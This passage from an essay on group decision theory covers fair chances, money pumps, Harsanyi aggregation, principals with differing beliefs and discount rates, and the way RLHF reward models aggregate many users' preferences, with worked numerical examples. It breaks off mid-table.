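Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, argued that risks people have already borne still count. In his view, the couple should keep their original preferences after the news, taking into account the chances they have already had. In a passage quoted in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990), he objects that the exploitation argument assumes consequentialism, which is "essentially a dynamic version of the very separability that non-expected utility maximizers reject". Someone who thinks the value of one branch depends on the other branches has no reason to ignore them once chance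 has ruled them out.

For Alice and Bob, this means continuing to rank the cities by the product of their original prospects. If a city is worth a to Alice and b to Bob, its score is

(0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2a) × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2b),

which ranks the cities in the same order as (a + 1.2)(b + 4). The lost chance of California works like a head start of 1.2 for Alice and 4 for Bob. Atlanta then scores 2.1 × 4.2 = 8.82 and Boston scores 1.5 × 4.9 = 7.35, so the couple still prefers Atlanta and nobody can sell them the switch.

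In Machina's example of the mother with two children, the child who loses the coin toss argues that she should toss again, because she prefers tossing a coin to simply choosing the other child. She replies that he has had his chance. Ann and Ben's assistant can give the same reply. If it gave Ben a second toss whenever he lost the first, his chance of winning would be 75%. Ann would then expect 0.25 and Ben 0.675, for a product of only 0.169, so the assistant prefers to stop after one toss.

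### Is a lost chance a sunk cost?

*Money-Pump Arguments* rejects these defenses. If the couple prefers Boston when the time comes, it is irrational for them to choose Atlanta merely because they once planned to. If they avoid the problem by changing their preferences, that suggests something was wrong with the original ones. If they instead care about keeping to the plan for its own sake, they are letting a past decision matter after the reasons for it have gone, as people do when they let sunk costs influence them.

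A commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* argues that money pumps are bad because the victim ends up with less than they could have had. Someone who sticks to a plan when they could now do better also ends up with less, so the commenter finds it odd to insist on avoiding the first kind of loss but not the second.

These objections are strong when one person is choosing for herself, but weaker when two people are choosing together, because what is fair between people often depends on the past. If Alice lived alone, it would be hard to see why a job offer that never came should affect which city is better for her. But if she and Bob take vacations together and Bob chose the last one, Alice has a better claim to choose the next, and it isn't a sunk-cost mistake to take that into account.

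However, Bob enjoyed the vacation, whereas a lost chance of California gives him nothing to enjoy. Diamond and Harsanyi disagreed about whether the lost chance should count against him anyway. If Diamond was right that it should, the couple has a reason to keep to its plan. If he was wrong, fair chances gave the couple no reason to make the plan. The money pump can't settle this disagreement, because it works only if lost chances don't matter.

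Bradley and Stefánsson defend Diamond's side. They suggest that half a chance of a good can be worth more than half as much as the good itself, which makes it better to spread chances evenly. They accept that someone with this view will sometimes avoid information and care about when uncertainty is resolved. For example, if Alice and Bob can't trust themselves to keep to the plan, they do better by their own standard if they sign a contract before hearing about the job, and they would pay for the opportunity. This looks strange if information is only a means to better decisions, but less so if hearing the news first removes a chance that the couple wanted to share.

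### Who keeps Bob to the agreement?

Treating the couple as a single agent hides Bob's incentive to renege once the offer fails. He gets 0.2 in Atlanta and would get 0.9 in Boston. Walking away would leave him with nothing, but he could insist on bargaining again. Under the product rule, a fresh bargain would give Atlanta only a 39% chance, which would raise Bob's expected utility to about 0.63 and lower Alice's from 0.9 to 0.54. A promise gives Bob a reason not to renege, because breaking it would upset Alice. But if reneging would get him Boston for certain, the harm to him from breaking his promise has to exceed 0.7 before keeping it is in his interest.

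In *Process Fairness and Dynamic Consistency*, Trautmann and Wakker (2010) think changes of mind like this are common. They describe a game in which a random device proposes how to divide a pie between two players, and one of them, the responder, can accept the division or leave both with nothing. The device is equally likely to offer the responder all of the pie or none of it. A responder who cares about fair chances should accept getting none, because she had an equal chance of getting everything. This is easy to accept before the draw, when she is considering both possibilities, but afterwards she may see only an unfair division and reject it.

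In the experiments Trautmann and Wakker review, people clearly cared about fair chances when judging a situation in advance. When judging it afterwards, they more often looked only at the result, though some still cared about the chances. Trautmann and Wakker knew of no study that had directly tested whether the same people switch from one view to the other.

So unless Bob shares the couple's concern for lost chances, the plan needs a way to bind him. *Money-Pump Arguments* replies that a binding contract is an option the original problem didn't include, and that someone could charge for it. This is true, but then the issue is how much the contract costs, and many couples can sign one for much less than they would be willing to pay.

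An AI assistant could make commitment even easier. If Alice and Bob bargain once over the whole policy, they can give the assistant fixed weights that carry it out. With any ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's between 7:6 and 4:3, the assistant chooses California when it is available and Atlanta otherwise. At 1.25:1, for example, California scores 1.375, Atlanta 1.325 and Boston 1.275. The assistant doesn't need to remember the lost chance or resist a temptation, because it always prefers Atlanta to Boston. It also obeys the independence axiom, so the money pump doesn't work on it.

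### Would compensation be better?

One critic of Garrabrant's example argued that the couple should move to Boston and have Bob compensate Alice. The critic is right if Bob can transfer utility to Alice one for one. Bob could then give her 0.65 in Boston, leaving her with 0.95 and himself with 0.25, and both would be better off than in Atlanta.

Compensation also removes the conflict between early and late bargaining. The couple's total utility is 1.3 in California and 1.2 in Boston. Under the product rule, they would split the total equally wherever they lived, giving each 0.65 or 0.6. They therefore expect 0.64 each, whether they bargain before or after the news.

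Garrabrant agrees that a couple who can transfer utility at a fixed rate should maximize the sum and then compensate each other. He chose a large decision because compensation would be difficult. Bob may have no practical way to make up for a lifetime in the wrong city. An assistant that makes many small decisions for the same people can compensate them more easily, by favoring Alice in one decision to make up for another. The case for sticking to an unequal plan is strongest when a decision is large, rare and hard to compensate for.

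### Losing without an exploiter

A critic of the product rule doesn't need to assume that anyone is trying to take the group's money. Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, shows that a group can make everyone's prospects worse through its own choices. Ex ante prioritarianism takes each person's expected well-being, applies a function f that gives more weight to people with worse prospects, and adds up the results:

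f(U₁) + f(U₂) + … + f(Uₙ).

The function must be increasing and strictly concave, so that each further gain counts for less. The logarithm is such a function, and adding the logarithms of the expected gains ranks options in the same order as multiplying the gains. So if everyone's disagreement point is 0 and all expected gains are positive, the product rule is a form of ex ante prioritarianism, and Gustafsson's result applies to it.

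His decision tree begins with a fair coin toss, which determines the menu the group will face. These numbers fit the tree:

| | Equal option | Unequal option |
|---|---|---|
| Menu after heads (Alice, Bob) | (1, 1) | (1.9, 0.5) |
| Menu after tails (Alice, Bob) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 1.9) |

On either menu, the equal option has a product of 1 and the unequal option has a product of 0.95. A group that applies the product rule after the toss therefore picks the equal option whichever way the toss lands, and each person expects 1. If it picked the unequal option each way, each person would expect (1.9 + 0.5)/2 = 1.2. The same thing can happen with any strictly concave f, because the group will turn down some options that give one person slightly more than they take from the other.

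The group's choices violate what Gustafsson calls the weak sequential ex ante Pareto principle, which rules out a plan if another feasible plan gives everyone a higher expectation. A group that bargains separately over each menu can miss opportunities to help one person without hurting the other, but here both people have a lower expectation than they could have had. Foreseeing its later choices would not help the group, because it has no decision to make before the toss.

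A group that adds utilities with equal weights avoids the problem without any commitment, because each unequal option totals 2.4 and each equal one totals 2. But obeying the independence axiom isn't enough. The expected-product rule obeys the axiom and still prefers the equal options, so it too leaves both people with an expected utility of 1 instead of 1.2.

The product rule also gives the better result if the group ranks whole plans before the toss and then keeps to the one it chose. Planning to take the unequal option after either heads or tails gives Alice and Bob an expected 1.2 each, for a product of 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. Gustafsson objects that after heads, a group following this plan would knowingly choose 1.9 for Alice and 0.5 for Bob over 1 for each, which conflicts with the prioritarian concern for people who are worse off. The objection is weaker if the product rule is treated as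 a bargain, because Bob accepted the risk of 0.5 in return for an equal chance of 1.9.

### If nobody made a plan

Garrabrant also imagines that Alice and Bob never discussed what to do if California fell through. They got the job offer and decided to go, and then the funding disappeared. He suggests that they might still choose Atlanta, because that is what they would have planned if they had thought about it.

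This imaginary plan can depend on when the couple would have made it, and their preferences don't favor one date over another. Suppose the chance of a job in California was 80% last week but only 10% a month earlier. Last week they would have planned on Atlanta. A month earlier, the plan with Atlanta would have scored 0.84 × 0.28 = 0.235, and the plan with Boston 0.3 × 0.91 = 0.273, so they would have planned on Boston.

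Gustafsson makes the same objection to any rule that judges plans from a special moment in the past. That moment could be each agent's first decision. But if Alice chooses after heads and Bob chooses after tails, and neither has made a decision before, both will pick the equal option and they will again expect less than they could have had. The moment could instead be the beginning of time. But from there, some people might never be born, and it is unclear what well-being they should expect in the histories where they don't exist.

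This is a serious problem for a theory of what is right for everyone at all times, but less so for a particular group. A couple can count each person's chances from the day they agreed to decide together, and an assistant's principals can count theirs from the day they approved its policy, because that is when they accepted certain risks. If Alice and Bob never agreed to anything, Alice can't claim that Bob accepted the risk of Atlanta in return for a chance of California. New members are also a problem, since someone who joined yesterday didn't have the chances that the others had last year.

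### Utilities that depend on the offer

Another critic of Garrabrant's example thinks it doesn't threaten the independence axiom. The couple could have a single utility function that depends on whether the job offer came. It might give Atlanta a higher utility than Boston when an offer was possible but didn't come, while still ranking Boston above Atlanta when no offer was ever possible. The couple would then choose Atlanta because the offer didn't come, rather than because of a possible world in which it did.

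This reproduces their choices in the example, but knowing that the offer failed isn't enough to determine what they should do. After a failed offer, the product rule picks Atlanta if the chance of an offer was 80%, but Boston if it was 10%. The utility function must therefore also depend on the odds, and someone has to apply the product rule first to find out which utilities to assign. Counting fairness as part of the outcome has the same weakness.

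The proposal also conflicts with Harsanyi's Pareto condition if Alice and Bob care only about where they live. Each is then indifferent between living in Atlanta after a failed offer and living there when no offer was possible, and the same is true of Boston. By Pareto indifference, the couple must be indifferent too, so it can't rank the cities one way after a failed offer and the other way when no offer was possible. The critic's utility function preserves independence by letting the couple care about something that matters to neither member. If Bob minds having lost the job, his own utility function should include that, and it might well strengthen the case for giving him Boston.

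### The cost of never tossing a coin

How much a money pump matters depends partly on whether it must actually occur or only be possible. *Money-Pump Arguments* relies on the principle that if some possible situation would force a person with certain preferences to act irrationally, those preferences are irrational in every situation. *Money Pump with Foresight* questions whether exploitability always proves irrationality, partly because some pumps need a very persistent exploiter. For someone designing a group's decision rule, the likely losses from exploitation are only one drawback to weigh against others.

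A group that always picks a sure outcome can lose much more. Suppose Ann and Ben could each get a utility of 0.2 without the other. Neither A nor B is acceptable to both, because each option gives one of them nothing. If the assistant refuses to toss a coin between A and B, the only agreement left is C, which gives each of them 0.3. The toss would have given them expected utilities of 0.5 and 0.45. They lose the difference every time they face the same menu, even if no one exploits them.

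Under the weighted-sum rule, weights of 0.9:1 produce a tie, which the assistant may break by tossing a coin. A tiny improvement in A then makes it give Ann the prize every time. Under the product rule, raising A's value to Ann from 1 to 1.01 leaves the toss at exactly 50–50, if the disagreement point is still 0. A group that follows a weighted sum is safe from money pumps, but near a tie, someone who can offer it a very small benefit can decide who gets everything.

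Trautmann and Wakker point out that fair chances can also persuade people to join a group. In a team, only one person may be able to take the most attractive task. People who dislike unequal results may still take part if they have a fair chance of getting that task, and an organization can encourage them to judge the arrangement by that chance.

When similar decisions recur, people can take turns instead. If the assistant alternates between A and B, Ann and Ben do as well on average as they would with the coin, and each sees the other lose half the time. Alice and Bob can't do this because they plan to buy one house and stay there.

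## When members disagree about facts or about time

Ann and Ben have so far agreed on every probability. But people who share an assistant may also disagree about what will happen, or about how much the future matters. The weighted-sum rule then has problems even if nobody cares about fair chances.

### The locked safe

Dai's 2008 message on voluntary mergers gives a simple example in which two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock. The next day, they can try combinations at a cost of $1 per combination. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of $1 at 2. Each is 90% sure it has guessed the combination, but their guesses differ because they have different priors, the probabilities they held before seeing any evidence.

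If the AIs stay separate, each tries its own guess and expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is more than 2. If they merge into an AI that averages their beliefs, the merged AI gives each guess a 45% chance of being right. It expects only 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 from a guess, which is less than 2, so it tries neither. The original AIs can foresee this and refuse to merge.

The merged AI obeys every axiom of expected utility theory, including independence, but it violates the ex ante Pareto principle. Both original AIs would favor a plan that tries both guesses and gives the contents to whichever AI was right, because each expects 2.7 from it. The merged AI rejects the plan because it expects only 2.7 in total, while the two dollars are worth 4 in other uses.

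Members can disagree about facts even when they all reason well. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) points out that objective probabilities may not exist for one-off events, such as a hypothetical war or financial crisis in 2060. Savage's 1954 version of expected utility theory therefore uses each person's subjective probabilities and allows rational people to differ.

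### One probability and one utility

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, asked whether a group could maximize expected utility by combining its members' beliefs into one set of probabilities and, separately, their values into one utility function. They required the group to accept any belief that all its members share, and never to choose an option when another was better for everyone. They proved that the group must then take its beliefs from a single member.

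Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, summarizes a related result he proved in 1995. Suppose the members and the group all obey Savage's axioms, and the members differ enough in both beliefs and values. If the group also shares every strict preference that all its members have, it must copy one member's probabilities or one member's utilities. Under strong Pareto, no group preference satisfies these conditions.

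To see where the conflict comes from, suppose Ann and Ben each get a utility of 1 from winning a prize and 0 otherwise, and both can win. Ann thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 80%, and Ben thinks it is 20%. They agree about the odds of lotteries that use coins or dice.

| Plan | Ann expects | Ben expects | Lottery with the same expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both win if it rains, neither if it's dry | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% only Ann wins, 20% only Ben wins |
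| Ann wins if it rains, Ben wins if it's dry | 0.8 | 0.8 | 80% both win, 20% neither wins |

Harsanyi's theorem applies to the lotteries, so the group's utility is a weighted sum. Let Ann's weight be w and Ben's 1 − w, and let p be the group's probability of rain. By Pareto indifference, each plan must be as good for the group as the lottery beside it:

p = 0.8w + 0.2(1 − w)

wp + (1 − w)(1 − p) = 0.8.

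Substituting the first equation into the second gives 1.2w(1 − w) = 0, so w must be 0 or 1. The group has to adopt either Ann's probability and utility or Ben's. With equal weights, p would be 0.5 and the second plan would score 0.5, so the group would prefer a 60% chance that both win, although Ann and Ben each prefer the second plan.

Giving up independence does not help much here. Savage's counterpart of the axiom, the sure-thing principle, says that results that will be the same whatever one chooses shouldn't affect the choice. Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi’s theorem without the sure-thing principle*, let both the members and the group violate it, for example by disliking bets with unknown odds. He kept the independence axiom for lotteries with known probabilities and required the group to respect dominance, meaning that it likes one plan at least as much as another if it likes the first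 plan's result at least as much in every possible state of the world. He found that such a group can satisfy strong Pareto only if everyone maximizes expected utility and has the same beliefs.

### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Ann and Ben both like the second plan, Ann because she expects rain and Ben because he doesn't. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity. In his main example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbor. One group wants the bridge because they think it will sweep away the country's traditional way of life. The other group wants it because they think it will bring a little more convenience and leave traditions alone. Mongin argues that their agreement gives an international organization no reason to fund the bridge, because an observer who respects people's preferences should also consider their reasons, and here the reasons conflict.

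Mongin thinks the same problem can arise without uncertainty. In another version of the story, everyone knows that the bridge will end the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. Each group welcomes one effect and dislikes the other, but thinks the bridge is worth it overall. This version is less convincing because an ordinary sale has the same structure. The seller of a bicycle is glad to get the money and sorry to lose the bicycle, while the buyer feels the reverse, and few people would say that their agreement should be ignored. The buyer's and seller's beliefs about what they will get can both be true, unlike Ann's and Ben's beliefs about the chance of rain.

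Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two men who agree to fight a duel. Each man's utility is 1 if he wins, 0 if there is no duel and −5 if he dies, so he prefers to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five in six. If each man puts his own chance at 90%, his expected utility from the duel is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. But someone who gives each man a 50% chance calculates an expected utility of 0.5 − 2.5 = −2 for each.

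Gilboa and colleagues therefore restrict Pareto indifference to options whose probabilities all the members agree on. They prove that a group satisfies this weaker condition exactly when its utility function is a linear combination of its members' utility functions and its probabilities are a linear combination of their probabilities. The result for utilities is Harsanyi's theorem. For probabilities, the proof starts with any event that every member thinks is 50% likely. Every member is indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning it if the event doesn't, so the group must be indifferent too, which means it also gives the event a probability of 50%. The rest of the proof extends this to all other events.

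A group of this kind satisfies every expected utility axiom and gives up only the requirement to respect spurious unanimity. Dai's merged AI is also such a group. A government deciding whether to allow duels can reasonably overrule both men, but overruling the members is less useful as a rule for a voluntary merger, because the two AIs can refuse to join.

Averaging beliefs can also be a mistake when people know different things. In an example from Mongin, two people each draw a ball from an urn in which 5% of the balls are white, put it back and keep its color secret. An observer asks each of them how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls between them. Both say 5%, so the average is also 5%. But someone who drew a black ball would have said 95%, so the observer can infer that both drew white balls and that the number is certainly even.

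If the two people heard each other's answers, they would reach the same conclusion as the observer. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people with the same prior can't knowingly continue to disagree, so sharing information can settle disputes like this one. It may not settle the dispute about the safe, since those AIs have different priors.

Averaging probabilities can also give different results depending on whether the group averages before or after updating on evidence. Suppose the group averages Ann's 80% and Ben's 20% to get 50%, then sees dark clouds, which are four times as likely before a rainy day as before a dry one. Its probability of rain rises to 80%. But if Ann and Ben first update their own beliefs, to 94% and 50%, the average is only 72%. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) shows that, given continuity and a minimal Pareto condition, a group that maximizes expected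 utility and updates consistently must combine beliefs geometrically, as in logarithmic pooling, while still adding utilities. In the example, geometric pooling gives 80% in either order. However, a group that pools geometrically wouldn't open the safe, because by symmetry neither guess can have more than a 50% chance, which makes it worth at most 1.5.

Ordinary averaging can also produce 80% if the group raises Ann's weight from 50% to 68% to reflect that she thought the clouds more likely than Ben did.

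### Giving more weight to the better predictor

A similar shift in weights lets a group respect all of its members' unanimous preferences, if it also stops using a single set of probabilities. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, derived the rule in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017). Suppose Ann and Ben choose a policy for their assistant before it observes anything. By the same geometric argument as before, every efficient policy maximizes

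w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]

for some weights. The difference is that E₁ now uses Ann's probabilities and E₂ uses Ben's. Each expectation is a sum over everything the assistant might observe. After it has observed o, it should therefore choose the action that maximizes

w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂ | o].

P₁(o) is the probability Ann gave to those observations, given the actions the assistant has taken, and E₁[U₁ | o] is her expected utility after seeing them. So the assistant uses each person's own beliefs to judge what is good for that person. It also multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what happened. If everyone always gives the same probabilities, their relative weights never change and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's.

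Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, illustrate the rule with a cake. With Ann and Ben as the two principals, each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about its color, but Ann is 90% sure that it will be red and Ben is 90% sure that it will be green. If the assistant starts with weights of 0.5 each and sees a red cake, the weights become 0.45 for Ann and 0.05 for Ben:

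| After a red cake | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All to Ann | 0.45 × 30 | 13.5 |
| Half each | 0.45 × 20 + 0.05 × 20 | 10 |
| All to Ben | 0.05 × 30 | 1.5 |

Ben gets the whole cake if it is green, and Ann gets it otherwise. Beforehand, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this bet on the color, compared with 20 from an even split.

No fixed weights can produce this policy. If Ann's share of the weight is above two-thirds, the assistant gives her the whole cake whatever its color. If her share is below one-third, it always gives Ben the whole cake, and in between it always splits the cake. Breaking ties by color does not help, because Ben still never gets more than half when Ann's share is exactly two-thirds, and Ann never does when it is exactly one-third.

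The shift can be gradual. Suppose Ann thinks each of a series of cakes has a 60% chance of being red, Ben thinks 40%, and both treat the colors as independent. After one red cake, Ann has 60% of the weight, so they still split that cake. After a second, she has 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%, so she gets all of that one. With the original probabilities of 90% and 10%, three red cakes in a row would leave Ben with 1/730 of the weight. He could accept this policy because he thought three reds in a row had only a one in a thousand chance.

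The same rule makes a merger possible in Dai's example. The merged AI judges each guess by the beliefs of the AI that made it, so it tries both. If one guess opens the lock, most of the weight shifts to the AI that made it, and that AI gets the contents.

Under this rule, the assistant calculates as if a weighted coin had selected either a world where Ann's beliefs are accurate and her utility is what matters, or one where Ben's beliefs and utility play those roles. It updates its beliefs about which world it is in. Critch suggests that if a person's mind combined several outlooks this way, a shift toward one set of values might feel like discovering the answer to a moral question.

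### Does the shift violate independence?

The assistant can appear to violate the independence axiom. Before it sees the cake, it scores giving everything to Ann at 15, giving everything to Ben at 15 and splitting the cake at 20. Yet it scores the bet at 27, although the bet always gives one of them everything. It seems to prefer a gamble to each of its possible results, as Diamond's supporters do.

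But the independence axiom concerns mixtures with known probabilities. A fair coin toss between giving everything to Ann and giving everything to Ben scores 15, the same as giving everything to either one. Any mixture of two policies scores the average of their scores, weighted by probability, so the assistant's ranking satisfies the axiom. The bet scores more only because Ann and Ben disagree about its odds.

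The assistant violates dominance instead. It ranks an even split above giving the whole cake to either person, yet it prefers a policy that gives the whole cake to Ann if it is red and to Ben if it is green. It also violates state-independence, the assumption in Savage's theory that an outcome's value doesn't depend on the event that led to it, because it cares nine times as much about Ann as about Ben after seeing a red cake, and the reverse after seeing a green one. In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts and State-Dependent Utility Theory*, Mongin examined what follows from relaxing this assumption. According to Zuber, Mongin showed that a group can then maximize a weighted sum of its members' own expected utilities despite their different beliefs.

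### When the assistant knows more than its principals

If the assistant has better information than Ann and Ben, the rule that shifts weights can be worse for them than a policy based on the assistant's own beliefs, because the rule relies on theirs. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, raises this objection to *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, the 2018 version of Critch's work. Suppose the assistant knows that red and green cakes are equally common. The bet then gives Ann and Ben an expected utility of 15 each, while an even split would give them 20 each. Whichever color the cake turns out to be, the bet produces a total utility of 30 instead of 40.

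The rule does use what the assistant observes, because it updates Ann's and Ben's beliefs on the same observations. It ignores the assistant's other knowledge, such as a better understanding of how bakers choose colors. The assistant could explain this to Ann and Ben before they settle on a policy, and if they believe the explanation, they will no longer want the bet. Critch assumes that each principal already knows what the other believes and still disagrees. He notes that this is unrealistic when one of them has seen things that the other hasn't, and suggests that they might trade information for weight.

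Pitis recommends trying to unify people's probabilities, which seems right for an assistant that its users have good reason to trust. But rivals may not trust a shared system's judgment over their own. Critch and Russell were partly concerned with countries that might otherwise race to build separate military AI systems, and such countries may insist that a joint system not override their forecasts.

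Even then, the rule doesn't reward honesty about beliefs, a problem that Critch leaves for future work. Suppose Ann is 90% sure that the cake will be red, Ben thinks either color is equally likely, and they start with equal weights. If Ann reports her belief truthfully, she has 64% of the weight after a red cake. That is just too little to get the whole cake, so they split it and she gets 20. After a green cake, she has only 17% of the weight and gets nothing. She therefore expects 0.9 × 20 = 18. If she claims to think that both colors are equally likely, they will always split the cake and she will get 20.

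The policy also has to remain in force after its bets are settled. If the cake turns out to be red, Ben may want to renege, as Bob might if the job in California falls through.

### Different discount rates

A disagreement about time causes a similar problem even if everyone has the same beliefs. In reinforcement learning, a discount factor multiplies a reward's value once for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 after one step and 0.81 after two.

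Pitis begins with an agent that has two objectives, work and play. A day of play gives a reward of 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work gives 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds up the two discounted totals:

| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

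The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But if the agent repeats the calculation tomorrow, it will reach the same answer and play again. It will put off work every day and end up with the worst plan in the table.

Today, the agent values a day of play tomorrow at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and a day of work tomorrow at 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so it plans to work. When tomorrow comes, play is worth 0.5 and work 0.3. The agent's state is the same every day, so a fixed reward that depends only on its current state and action can't make it play on the first day and work on the second.

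Pitis proves that this problem is general. If preferences depend only on the current state, no method of combining objectives meets all of his conditions. The preferences of every objective and of the combined agent must satisfy the expected utility axioms, and plans made under them must be carried out. The agent must respect Pareto indifference. The method must work for any discount factors, and every objective must affect the combined preferences.

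To see why, let V₁ and V₂ be the differences that a choice between two plans makes to the objectives from tomorrow on. Today's value can be calculated by discounting each objective at its own rate and then adding:

w₁γ₁V₁ + w₂γ₂V₂,

where γ₁ and γ₂ are the discount factors. An agent with fixed weights and a single discount factor γ could instead add first and then discount:

γ(w₁V₁ + w₂V₂).

The two results have to match whatever V₁ and V₂ are. With weights other than zero, this requires γ₁ = γ = γ₂.

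The agent can solve this by multiplying each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor every day. After one day, the weight on play is 0.5 and the weight on work is 0.9. Play then scores 0.25 and work scores 0.27, so the agent works as planned. If the discount factors never change, the agent can calculate the weights from the number of days that have passed. Pitis also allows the factors to depend on what the agent does, in which case the agent has to remember the product of the factors so far for each objective.

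The independence axiom holds here too, because at each point in the agent's history its preferences over lotteries satisfy all the expected utility axioms. Pitis instead drops the assumption that these preferences depend only on the current state. An agent whose preferences do depend only on the current state, and that adds up its objectives again each day, violates dynamic consistency: like the agent that never gets to work, it fails to carry out its own plans.

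For an assistant with two principals, this means the more patient one's preferences gradually come to dominate. If Ann's discount factor is 0.9 a year, Ben's is 0.5 and their weights start out equal, Ann has about 19 times Ben's weight after five years. Ben may accept this at the start because he cares little about what happens five years later. But once those five years have passed, he will care much more about what happens then and may regret the agreement.

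Pitis thinks this is a strong reason not to insist on dynamic consistency over long periods, because it lets the first decision-makers control everyone who comes later. He proposes "historical discounting", in which the influence of earlier weights gradually fades and current preferences replace them. In one example, the agent comes to want a day of play every ten days. If the old weights keep 98% of their influence at each step, the agent plays once, works for 50 days and then plays every tenth day. By its original standard, this plan is worth 3.198, almost as much as the 3.2 it would get from working forever after the first day.

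## Which rules AI training methods apply to many people's preferences

Most of the rules so far assume that everyone's utilities are known, but the developers of a language model have to infer them, usually from people's choices between pairs of answers. Any method that turns those choices into one model is an aggregation rule, even if nobody picked it for that purpose.

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the language model against a single reward model fitted to everyone's choices. To fit the reward model r, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that people pick answer x over answer y with probability σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). During reinforcement learning, developers also penalize the language model for diverging from the model it started as. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe both steps in *Distortion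 of AI Alignment*.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer and then draws one, so its response to a prompt is a lottery over answers. The training objective ranks these lotteries. If each answer has a fixed score and a lottery's score is the average of those scores weighted by probability, the objective is linear in the probabilities and satisfies the independence axiom. If the objective is curved, it can rank a mixture of lotteries above every lottery in the mixture, which violates the axiom.

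### One reward model for everyone

The reward model assigns each answer a fixed number, so expected reward is linear in the probabilities of the answers. By Harsanyi's theorem, a ranking by expected reward must either follow a weighted sum of users' utilities or violate Pareto indifference. The ranking learned from pooled comparisons generally doesn't follow such a sum, so it generally violates Pareto indifference.

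*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that the fitted reward ranks answers by Borda count if developers compare every pair equally often. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. Suppose 55% of users have Ann's preferences, 45% have Ben's, and everyone always picks the answer they like better. The table shows the Borda counts before and after developers add C⁻, a slightly worse version of C that is worth 0.2 to everyone.

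| | Without C⁻ | With C⁻ |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 55% | 55% |
| Option B | 45% | 45% |
| Option C | 50% | 67% |
| Option C⁻ | – | 33% |

Adding C⁻ makes C the winner, so the method violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It also ranks C above a coin toss between A and B, which averages 50%, although every user would prefer the toss. This happens because the Borda count adds up each user's percentile rank for an answer, not their utility. C was in the middle of everyone's list, and adding C⁻ raises C's percentile rank.

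Users can also gain by lying. If Ann's group claims to prefer C⁻ to C, C's count falls to 48% and A wins again.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the reward ranks answers by average utility if people's differences from the average are independent across answers and follow the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for each. This fails when a few people care a lot about one answer. In their example, a college admissions chatbot learns to leave out a grant for low-income students because most of its users are well off and would rather read about something else.

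A better method of fitting can't always solve this, as an example from Gölz and colleagues shows. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and someone who values x above y by an amount d picks x with probability σ(5d). Just under 20% of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. Everyone else values the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. The special answer has an average utility of about 0.2, compared with about 0.08 for the others. Yet it wins exactly half of its comparisons, because the minority picks it 99% of the time and the majority picks it 38% of the time. If each user makes one anonymous comparison, no amount of data reveals which answer is special. With many possible answers and choices this sensitive to differences in utility, no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best achievable average utility.

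Aouad and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming that users' utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. They also explain that the standard fit goes wrong because it gives less weight to people with stronger preferences. When the differences between answers follow a normal distribution, the fit multiplies each user's utilities by the average of p(1 − p), where p is the user's probability of picking the first answer in a pair. This factor is 0.25 for someone who picks at random and about 0.05 for someone who picks their preferred answer 95% of the time.

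The paper's own method, the sign estimator, also did better on a second measure in the simulation described earlier. With each set of preferences represented as a direction in space, the angle between the estimated and true averages fell from 63° to 41°, which is still a large error. A language model supplied the preferences of all 200 personas, so the method still needs to be tested on real people.

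### Randomness from the penalty

The penalty for straying from the starting model makes the full RLHF objective curved. Write π for the trained model's probabilities, π₀ for the starting model's, and R for the reward. Training maximizes

E_π[R] − β × KL(π, π₀),

where β sets the strength of the penalty and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over all answers y. The best policy is

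π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β).

Suppose the reward model has learned the average of Ann's and Ben's utilities perfectly, so that R is 0.5 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.3 for C. Suppose also that β is 0.1 and the starting model is equally likely to pick each option. The values of exp(R/β) are about 148, 90 and 20, so the trained model picks A 57% of the time, B 35% and C 8%.

Ben now has a chance of getting his way, but not because the objective rewards fairness. The model would choose with the same probabilities if Ann were the only user and her utilities for A, B and C were 0.5, 0.45 and 0.3. A fair lottery would give C no chance, since Ann and Ben both prefer the coin toss to it. Ben's chance also depends on the starting model. If that model gave A 98% and B and C 1% each, training would leave B with 0.6%.

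The objective still violates the independence axiom:

| | Expected reward | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
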